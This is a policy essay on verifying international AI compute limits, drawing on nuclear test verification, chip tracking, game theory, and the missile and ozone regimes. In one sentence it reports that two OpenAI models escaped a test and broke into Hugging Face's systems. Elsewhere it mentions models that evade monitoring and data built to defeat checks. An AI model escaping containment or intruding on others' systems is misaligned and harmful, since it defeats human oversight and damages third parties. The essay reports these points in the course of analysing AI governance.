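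The United States and the Soviet Union estimated the size of each other's explosions from seismic waves. But waves from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, weaken less as they travel through the earth than waves from Nevada do. A formula based on American tests therefore made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The Reagan administration relied partly on such estimates when it accused Moscow of probable violations.

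American officials wanted to measure nuclear explosions on site by running a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent down it show how much of the cable is left from moment to moment. Scientists can calculate the size of the explosion from the speed of the shock wave. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which do not require foreigners to work next to a nuclear weapon.

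The two governments agreed to try both methods at both sites. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The host country also took its own measurements for comparison. Each side gave the other data on five earlier tests, which the recipient could use to correct its seismic formula. To protect the weapons' design, the cable ran through a separate hole several metres from the bomb, and equipment on the line blocked unwanted signals.

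In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. Improved political relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered at least as much as the measurements. Earlier cooperation between scientists also helped. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, installed seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan.

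The two sides in the experiment were equals who had negotiated the treaty together, so the experiment does not show that an outsider would accept checks designed by others. But neither side had to accept the treaty's obligations before learning what verification involved. A regime could likewise invite a rival to try out a verification method before asking it for a commitment.

### What has to be checked for AI

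A nuclear test is over in an instant and shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres. Training an AI model takes weeks or months inside a building that looks the same whatever its computers are doing. To establish that a state is following a rule on large models, according to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm four things:

- the state trained and used its declared models in the way it says
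- those models, and their data and code, meet the rule, for example by passing a required test
- the state has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres
- it has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four. It could give inspectors everything they ask for at nine data centres and train a forbidden model at a tenth site.

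Verification therefore starts with an inventory of chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and Belfield notes that many of the steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would bar anyone from keeping more computing power together outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025).

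Members already have some sales and customs records, but no international register tracks each chip through its life. Customs records omit smuggled chips, and members have no sales records for the AI chips made in Chinese factories. Without the rival's cooperation, members could only estimate how many chips it has.

The state would then declare its data centres, with the number of chips in each and what they are used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a detailed version for companies, in which each company would log every job its chips perform, including the chip-hours and type of work, and independent auditors would check the log. Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

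Even a 6% margin of error is a lot for a large country. If a state declared 100,000 chips and auditors could be wrong by 6%, they could miss 6,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, double the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Some companies already publish a little of this information. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic found that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety work. The figure is self-reported and covers only that week, and nobody has an equivalent for a country.

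### Watching a training run

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a limit that several well-known models already exceed. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

Inspectors can calculate how quickly a data centre could cross that threshold and others. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed. Together they perform:

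10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. At the price given by Scher and colleagues, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford.

| Threshold | Time for the 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 (approval and monitoring required under the Scher plan) | 42 minutes |
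| 10^24 (prohibited under the Scher plan) | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 29 days |
| 10^26 (the revoked US order) | 289 days |

An inspector visiting once a month could miss a training run that went far past the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access until devices could do more of the monitoring.

Checking a declared run without taking a copy of the model is harder. One method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the verifier picks two consecutive saved versions at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier version, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks that the result matches the later one. Sensors that measure electricity use can then show whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' work. Baker and colleagues believe this could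 work with existing chips, but researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to defeat this check, and somebody has to build the trusted computers.

AI chips could also provide measurements. Some already have security features that check which software they load and keep data encrypted while they process it. Engineers might extend these features to record what a chip has done. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give the clearest view, but it raises severe security problems, including reliance on suppliers that the other side does not trust. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust an American chip that reports on its user, and American officials would similarly distrust a Chinese one.

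Network taps avoid some of this difficulty. They are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips so that a computer can compare it with the declared job. Both sides could examine the design before installation, and the taps could be added to chips already in use. The strongest versions would still need new hardware around the chips, and researchers have not yet shown that they can prove from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the declared job.

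Some proposed verification hardware would also block a chip from doing forbidden work. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such equipment and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. An outsider without a vote would have particular reason to insist on this, because if members alone could switch off its chips, they would have far more power over it than a vote would give it over them.

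### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can find things that sensors miss. They can check for tampering, compare the number of chips in a hall with the number declared, and interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree. Surprise inspections would matter most for undeclared sites. But the rival must let inspectors in, and if it takes two weeks to approve a visit, staff can remove a good deal of evidence. An undertaking should therefore specify how quickly inspectors may enter. It could also treat a refusal as a violation, an approach Baker and colleagues compare with practice in nuclear inspections.

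A whistleblower programme gives employees a protected way to report violations. Baker and colleagues rate it among the methods closest to ready, because it needs no new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, that falls to about 18%.

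The second figure may be more realistic in a country that punishes such reports as spying. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security, and an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would take a great risk. American engineers who reported a classified project to a Chinese-led inspectorate would also face prosecution. A government could promise not to punish reports made under the programme, but this would help only if employees believed it. Employees' choices are also not independent, since a government can select loyal staff for a secret project.

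| Check | Available now | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Partial sales and customs records | A shared register, and counts of domestic and smuggled chips |
| Data-centre declarations | Companies' own figures, satellite images of large sites | Audits that withstand deliberate cheating |
| Monitoring of training runs | Developers' internal logs | Trusted computers, and tests for faked data and code |
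| Measurements on chips | Security features in some chips | Designs and software that a rival can trust |
| Network taps and power sensors | Some components | Purpose-built devices, tamper-proof housings and methods of analysis |
| Inspections and interviews | Methods from arms control | An agreed right of entry |
| Whistleblowers | Programmes that could start quickly | Protection against the employee's own government |

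Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers, three based on technology and three on people, with national intelligence as the sixth. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. Most of the technical layers don't yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined state, and the layers that do exist depend on the people that state controls most closely.

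### How better algorithms weaken compute thresholds

The 10,000-chip cluster would not reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, which would take about 30,000 such chips, but it may not need that many operations to train a highly capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

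Belfield wrote in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 operations and tens of millions of chips. He acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed the trend. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than one two-thousandth of that number of operations.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that it was consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Another participant concluded only that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

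The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed threshold goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The operations needed would fall below the prohibited level in the Scher plan in a little over two and a half years. After four years, the 16 chips that the plan allows outside monitored sites could train the model in about 20 weeks.

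Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long or whether every improvement works on small clusters. Its speed is also disputed. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives a far higher figure for how quickly later developers can match an existing model. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Members still should not dismiss the higher figure entirely, because a rival that wants to match last year's best model benefits from this kind of catching up.

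Members can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers, a tenth of the level it had earlier supported in California, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But a lower threshold covers more harmless models and adds sites to inspect, and a non-member's commitment stays at the old level unless that state accepts the change. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction is much harder to verify, because a researcher can test an idea with few chips and quickly explain it to a colleague.

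OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models' capabilities by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that it omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. According to Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to its own development.

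Those measures track the danger more closely than compute does, but they require access to the model and the laboratory. Members can estimate from abroad how many chips a rival has, but not how well an unreleased model evades monitoring. As algorithms improve, verification will therefore depend more on the rival's consent.

### The July 2026 staff letter

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. The signatories were most worried that AI systems might begin to design their successors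 faster than people could understand or control them.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would pull ahead, and that the laboratories wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was slowing down together. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

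The signatories build frontier AI, so their statement is good evidence that the necessary tools did not exist. It is weaker evidence that their employers would accept being checked. The statement commits no company to anything, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

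Events since then show how little outsiders can check, even within one country. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that Anthropic's own documents were the only source for both the original date and the delay. Chinese officials have even less chance of confirming the delay, so they have little reason to treat it as restraint that China should match.

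### Access for evaluators in China and the United States

An international inspectorate would be easier to build if each country already let evaluators into its companies, but the two countries approach such access differently.

Chinese law gives the state access to information about some AI models. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, companies must cooperate when regulators inspect them, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical support. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt models that have not been released to the public, including the research models that would worry a foreign government most.

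American proposals focus more on what happens inside laboratories. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and to have companies give outside experts the same access as employees. These evaluators could examine a model before its release and check whether staff follow the safety rules. But this is a company executive's proposal, not law, so for now access depends on the companies' willingness.

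A voluntary review of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. The company gave the American research group METR internal data and let it interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. A rival government would have to decide whether to trust an American group's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

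Neither country's approach gives foreign evaluators a right of entry, though some Chinese experts favour stronger controls at home. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that at a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for strict safety rules modelled on civil aviation, with compulsory incident reporting. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first but would restrict systems that could change their own goals. Neither supported a general slowdown. Members may therefore find it easier to agree with China on checking particular dangerous systems than on limiting the whole industry.

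The two sides could start with a joint experiment like the one in 1988. Each would train a small, old and already public model on a few hundred chips in a separate building. It would keep the amount of compute secret while the other side's engineers estimated it from power sensors and a network tap that both had examined. Both sides would then compare the estimates with the true figures. In a second round, the hosts could try to hide an extra training run. Neither side would expose a valuable model or accept a limit on its companies, and members would not have to give the rival a vote. If the visiting engineers failed to find the hidden run, both governments would know not to rely on those instruments in an agreement.

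## When an outside state has reason to cooperate

Inspections and sensors give members some chance of catching an outsider that breaks a promise. Whether that chance is high enough to deter cheating depends on how much the outsider would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught. Since the outsider has no vote to lose, members need something else they can withdraw as a penalty.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

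Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each choose between restraint and racing. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Both race if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, each has to consider how the other will respond later, and restraint can be the better choice.

Suppose members and an outsider have both promised to test their largest models before release. Each year the outsider gets one of three payoffs:

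- T if it cheats while members keep their promise
- R if both sides keep their promise
- P if both race.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The outsider's government weights next year at δ (delta) relative to this year, so with a δ of 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 80% of the same benefit now. Members have a chance q of catching cheating in any one year. They find out only at the end of the year, so the outsider gets T for that year even if it is caught. If it is caught, both sides race permanently from then on.

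Keeping the promise for good is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Racing for good is worth P/(1 − δ). An outsider that cheats this year gains T − R. If members catch it, it gets P instead of R every year from next year, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays when the gain is no larger than that loss multiplied by the chance of detection:

T − R ≤ q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

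Solving for q gives the lowest chance of detection that makes restraint worthwhile:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

The same condition applies to an outsider that plans to cheat every year until members catch it, because it faces the same choice each year.

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the outside state gains 2 from a year of cheating. If δ is 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15 to it and permanent racing is worth 5. If caught cheating, it loses 0.8 × (15 − 5), or 8, so members need at least a 2/8, or 0.25, chance of catching it. If δ is 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and racing 2.5. The state then loses 0.6 × (7.5 − 2.5), or 3, if caught, and the chance must be at least 0.67. If δ is 0.5, members must be certain to catch every violation, and if it is lower, even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating.

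### How expecting a decisive lead weakens restraint

A government may give little weight to next year because its leaders are impatient or, with AI, because it believes the contest will soon be over. Suppose a government cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 20% chance each year that one side will gain a lead so large that the other's threats no longer matter. Cooperation next year then counts for 80% as much as cooperation this year, so δ is 0.8, and the contest lasts five years on average. If the government puts the chance at 40% a year, δ falls to 0.6 and the average to two and a half years.

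Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028. A government that shared this expectation in 2026, and thought the arrival would settle the contest, might see an even chance of the contest ending in any given year. Its δ would then be 0.5, and only certain detection would deter it. But Anthropic describes the rivalry as a contest with no finish line, which would make δ higher. The right value depends on whether the first country to build transformative AI could keep others from catching up, which nobody knows yet.

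The prospect of a decisive lead also makes cheating more profitable. If the payoff from cheating (T) rises from 5 to 9 while the discount factor (δ) stays at 0.8, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 75%.

Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. If the outsider comes to believe that a race could end in loss of control, it will value mutual racing less. Lowering P from 1 to −1 halves the required chance of detection, to 12.5%. A government might even conclude that a model it had trained in secret would endanger its own country. If that lowers T to R or below, the government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Evidence about a shared danger can therefore reduce the need for inspection, and consultation is one way to provide it.

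### What the model leaves out

In the model, members never accuse an honest outsider, but real instruments make mistakes. If members wrongly conclude once in 20 years that an honest outsider has cheated, keeping the promise is worth less to the outsider, because it may lose the agreement anyway. With δ at 0.8, the required chance of catching real cheating rises from 25% to 35%.

Members may also be unwilling to race permanently, since racing hurts them too. If they would return to the agreement after three years, the outsider has less to fear, and members would need to catch 51% of violations to deter it. An outsider that expects them to return sooner will take more risks.

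The condition has to hold for members as well. A state that leads in AI may be tempted to cheat because it expects to win, and an outsider with no right to inspect has little chance of catching it. Even when the condition holds for both sides, restraint is only one possible outcome, because both will race if each expects the other to.

Governments are not single players, either. A company or a military laboratory may break a promise that the foreign ministry wants to keep. Nobody can measure T, R or P for a real country, so the formula cannot predict whether China will keep a particular promise. It can show which changes would make restraint easier, and two older regimes tried several of those changes.

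### China's missile export promises

In 1987 the Group of Seven formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members restrict exports of missiles and the technology to build them. Its strictest rules cover complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not based on a treaty, and its members decide by consensus. China was outside the regime and sold missiles abroad.

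In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 missiles. That November, China told Secretary of State James Baker that it would observe the regime's guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions. China confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions the following month. In August 1993 Washington imposed new sanctions after concluding that China was still sending M-11 technology to Pakistan.

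The two governments also disagreed about what China had promised. China gave the M-11's range as 280 kilometres, just under the limit, but that was with a warhead of about 800 kilograms, and the missile could fly further with a lighter one. In October 1994 China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kilograms 300 kilometres, whatever range the maker advertised, and the United States lifted the sanctions again. An undertaking on AI would similarly need to be based on what a model can do. If it covered only models marketed for scientific use, a company could avoid it by marketing the same model for another purpose.

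In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The United States waived sanctions for past sales and agreed to resume processing licences for Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. China published a missile export control list in 2002 that closely resembled the regime's own, and in 2004 it applied to join. Members did not admit it. American officials doubted that China enforced its new controls, and because the regime decided by consensus, a single objection was enough to block the application.

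China only partly changed its exports. It reportedly dropped a planned sale of M-9 missiles to Syria, and there is no public evidence that it has sold Pakistan complete missiles above the limit since the mid-1990s. But Chinese companies kept selling parts, materials and know-how to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese suppliers in 2024. According to press reports, China later sold longer-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. Chinese companies also sold armed drones to Middle Eastern governments at a time when the regime's guidelines discouraged the United States from selling its larger ones.

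This pattern fits the model in that China complied better where detection was more likely. Intelligence agencies can spot a complete missile more easily than a crate of gyroscopes. But China also wanted better relations with Washington during those years for reasons unrelated to missiles, so sanctions may explain only part of its compliance.

The United States never applied the model's permanent punishment. It lifted sanctions three times, each time in return for a more precise promise. This kept the bargaining going, but Chinese exporters also learned that penalties were temporary. China adopted most of the regime's rules and still was not admitted, whereas India, which had also followed the guidelines from outside, joined in 2016. An outside state that remembers this will want written membership criteria before it changes its laws in the hope of joining.

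### The Montreal Protocol's rule for non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made a state's access to trade depend on its conduct. Article 4 required the parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from states outside the treaty, and they later extended the restrictions to exports and to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. These restrictions meant that a factory could not escape the rules by moving to a country that had refused to sign.

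As an exception, paragraph 8 of the article let the parties trade with a non-party if their meeting found that the non-party fully complied with the protocol's controls and had submitted data to show this. In 1992 the parties applied the exception to Colombia, which joined the following year. A non-party could therefore keep its trade without joining, but it had to accept the same limits and reporting as the parties, and it had no vote on whether it had met them.

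States that had accepted those terms had little reason to stay outside, since joining required nothing more of them and gave them a vote. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The trade restrictions were not the only reason, and nobody can tell how many states would have joined because of them alone. China and India stayed out at first because they feared the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies had also begun to develop substitutes that they could sell.

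Ozone is also easier to regulate than AI because cheating leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Detection took years even though China was by then a party and legally bound to comply.

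An AI safety regime could adapt paragraph 8 by treating a non-member's companies like those of members if the non-member ran the same tests and supplied the same data. China could then comply without accepting the lower rank of an associate, but it would have to trust members to judge its compliance fairly. Members could reduce that worry by asking a technical panel to publish its findings on the data before they vote. Members would find it harder to refuse trade for political reasons if the panel had found that China complied.

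### What members can offer

An inducement works in the model if members provide it every year and withdraw it when they catch the outsider cheating. A single payment at the start has no effect, because the outsider keeps the money even if it gets caught cheating. The table shows how different measures change the minimum chance of detection.

| Measure | T, R, P | Minimum q if δ = 0.8 | Minimum q if δ = 0.6 |
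|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Benefit worth 1 a year until members detect cheating | 6, 4, 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| The same benefit, if it also makes cheating worth 2 more | 8, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Restriction that makes only cheating worth 1 less | 4, 3, 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Restriction that costs 1 a year whatever the outsider does | 4, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Other partners who make a breakdown cost 1 less a year | 5, 3, 2 | 0.50 | Impossible |

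Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to offer China, but they also help a state train the models it has promised not to train. In the table, offering such a benefit makes cheating harder to deter than offering nothing. Members can stop future deliveries but cannot recover the chips they have sold. Renting out computing power in members' data centres would be safer, because the owner could watch for very large training runs and cut off a customer within minutes. However, Chinese companies would be reluctant to train their best models on computers that a rival could inspect.

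Members could offer companies from outside states access to their markets. Suppose banks, hospitals and public agencies in member states could buy AI services only from companies whose models had passed the regime's tests. A Chinese company could qualify on the same terms as an American one, and members could withdraw its approval if it stopped testing. The company would earn revenue without gaining a new way to cheat. Members may still refuse access for other reasons, such as the risk that patients' records would reach a foreign government.

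Members can also stop sharing benefits, such as the dividend MacAskill proposes for countries in good standing, with a country that breaks its promise. These benefits would matter more to Togo than to China, which expects to earn its own profits from AI. They are worth little to anyone until the members' AI makes a great deal of money, and by then a rival may already have decided whether to race.

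A route to membership has the opposite weakness, since it gives an outsider a reason to cooperate only until the outsider joins. After that, the other members probably can't expel it, and in a body that decides by consensus, it can block their decisions. Members could instead admit outsiders in stages. An outsider might join working groups after two years of verified testing and get a vote on technical standards after five, and members would decide later whether to give it the remaining votes.

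The easiest inducement for members to offer is to let the outside state comment on drafts for as long as it supplies test results and incident reports. This offers the outsider less than trade does, and few governments would give up a military advantage for it. But the data also help members detect cheating, because they can compare each report with what they learn from other sources. Members could start with this exchange and add market access once they had some evidence that the outsider reports honestly.

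### Chip controls as leverage

Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chip exports to China could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the lead is large. It says a large lead would give Washington something to bargain with and relieve the pressure that a close race puts on companies and governments to skip safety work.

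Anthropic has good evidence that the chips matter. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and statements by Chinese executives that a shortage of chips holds back their models. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by the previous year, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A smaller American lead has not yet produced much openness about safety in China.

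None of this evidence shows that a larger lead would bring China to an agreement. Anthropic offers no case in which Beijing accepted a safety rule because China was behind. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. The missile promises are better evidence that pressure can work, because China made them while under sanctions and made them more precise when sanctions returned.

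Critics reply by citing what the political scientist John Herz called the "security dilemma" in 1950. Steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Washington may see a two-year lead as time for safety work, while Beijing may fear that it could not defend itself against American cyberattacks during those two years, and race harder to close the gap. In the model, that fear raises T and lowers δ, and both changes make restraint harder to sustain.

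Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this view some support in November 2026, when he described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip, and linked it to China's efforts to develop competing chips, Mint reports. A country that expects to lose its supply has reason to build its own, and every chip it makes at home reduces the value of American permission. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its largest chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. That is a fair reply to the claim that the controls created the effort, but they may still have sped it up.

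The timing of US-Chinese talks is weak evidence against the idea that a large lead makes agreement more likely. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the American lead in AI was larger by most estimates, and they agreed on nothing. In September 2026, with Chinese models much closer behind, the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. But some of the leaders and negotiators had changed, and AI systems had caused more accidents, so two meetings cannot settle the question.

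The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China's smaller share may still be enough to train a few dangerous models if developers can train leading models with fewer operations than planners once assumed, as Anthropic's disclosure in December suggests.

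A restriction gives the outsider a reason to cooperate only if cooperation will end it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat must come with an assurance that obeying will prevent the punishment, because someone who expects to be punished anyway has no reason to obey. The sanctions on Chinese missile exporters met this condition because Washington said what would get them lifted and then lifted them. In the table, a restriction that harms the outsider equally whether or not it cooperates does not change the required chance of detection.

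### The November 2026 chip rule

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

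The rule took effect as policy while the two governments were preparing for the next round of their AI dialogue. Mint reports that Bessent told CNBC remote access "has been curtailed" and that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. The negotiators had kept chip controls out of the talks, so China could not get them eased by promising to test its models or report incidents.

Supporters of the rule can point out that Xi met Trump that week anyway and promised more cooperation on AI. If China wants a warning channel for its own safety, it has reason to keep talking whatever happens to its chip supply. Critics can point out that by early December nobody had reported a formal meeting of the dialogue. But the rule may have had no effect on the talks, since slow staffing and vague terms could also explain the delay.

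Remote access is the form of chip supply that the United States could most easily withdraw, but it has restricted that access. It could restore some of it as an inducement, for example by letting Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power in return for test results and raising the limit after each year of compliance. Officials who believe any extra computing power helps the Chinese military would object, and the controls do provide some protection whether or not China cooperates. But those officials should then defend the controls as a way to slow China down, not as leverage for a safety agreement.

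### The World AI Cooperation Organization

An outsider has less to lose from a breakdown if it can turn to other partners. In the table, if those partners make up for half of its yearly loss, the chance of detection needed to give it reason to cooperate doubles from 25% to 50%. China has built one alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States has another, a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica.

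WAICO's 29 founding signatories in July 2026 included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None belonged to the Group of Seven or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Nine more countries signed within about a month, for a total of 38, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

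Signing does not make a country a full member. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the 38 signatories to approve the agreement. According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, the Russian government's acceptance took effect on 26 November and the agreement entered into force the same day, which would require a third ratification. The signatories had already gathered in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

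The organisation asks little of those who join. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI governance bodies and documents, including WAICO as China had proposed it before the signing. They found no existing multilateral body that was open to any state, applied no test of political values and built its agenda around development. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their scores so that others could check them. They rated WAICO among the least developed of the 15, giving it one point out of five for features such as a budget and voting rules. The July agreement has since added several of the missing parts on paper.

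WAICO competes with a safety regime mainly by offering access to technology. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to the Tehran Times. China cannot easily supply the computing power while its own companies are short of chips, but it can supply models. The Next Web reports that developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's Gemma and 227 million of Meta's Llama during 2026. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

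WAICO gives Chinese companies friendly markets and may bring China other governments' support for its position on standards, but it does not replace what China would lose if the United States cut it off from chips. A threat to exclude China from a group of safety institutes, however, would be less effective if 37 other countries were ready to discuss tests in Shanghai.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. The other founders were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Tanner and colleagues report that the founding declaration is nonbinding and that ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, brought the total to 24 signatories in June 2026. The Next Web later counted 25.

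On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which they reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also plan five working groups on subjects including supply chains, AI adoption and AI security, but none specifically on testing dangerous models.

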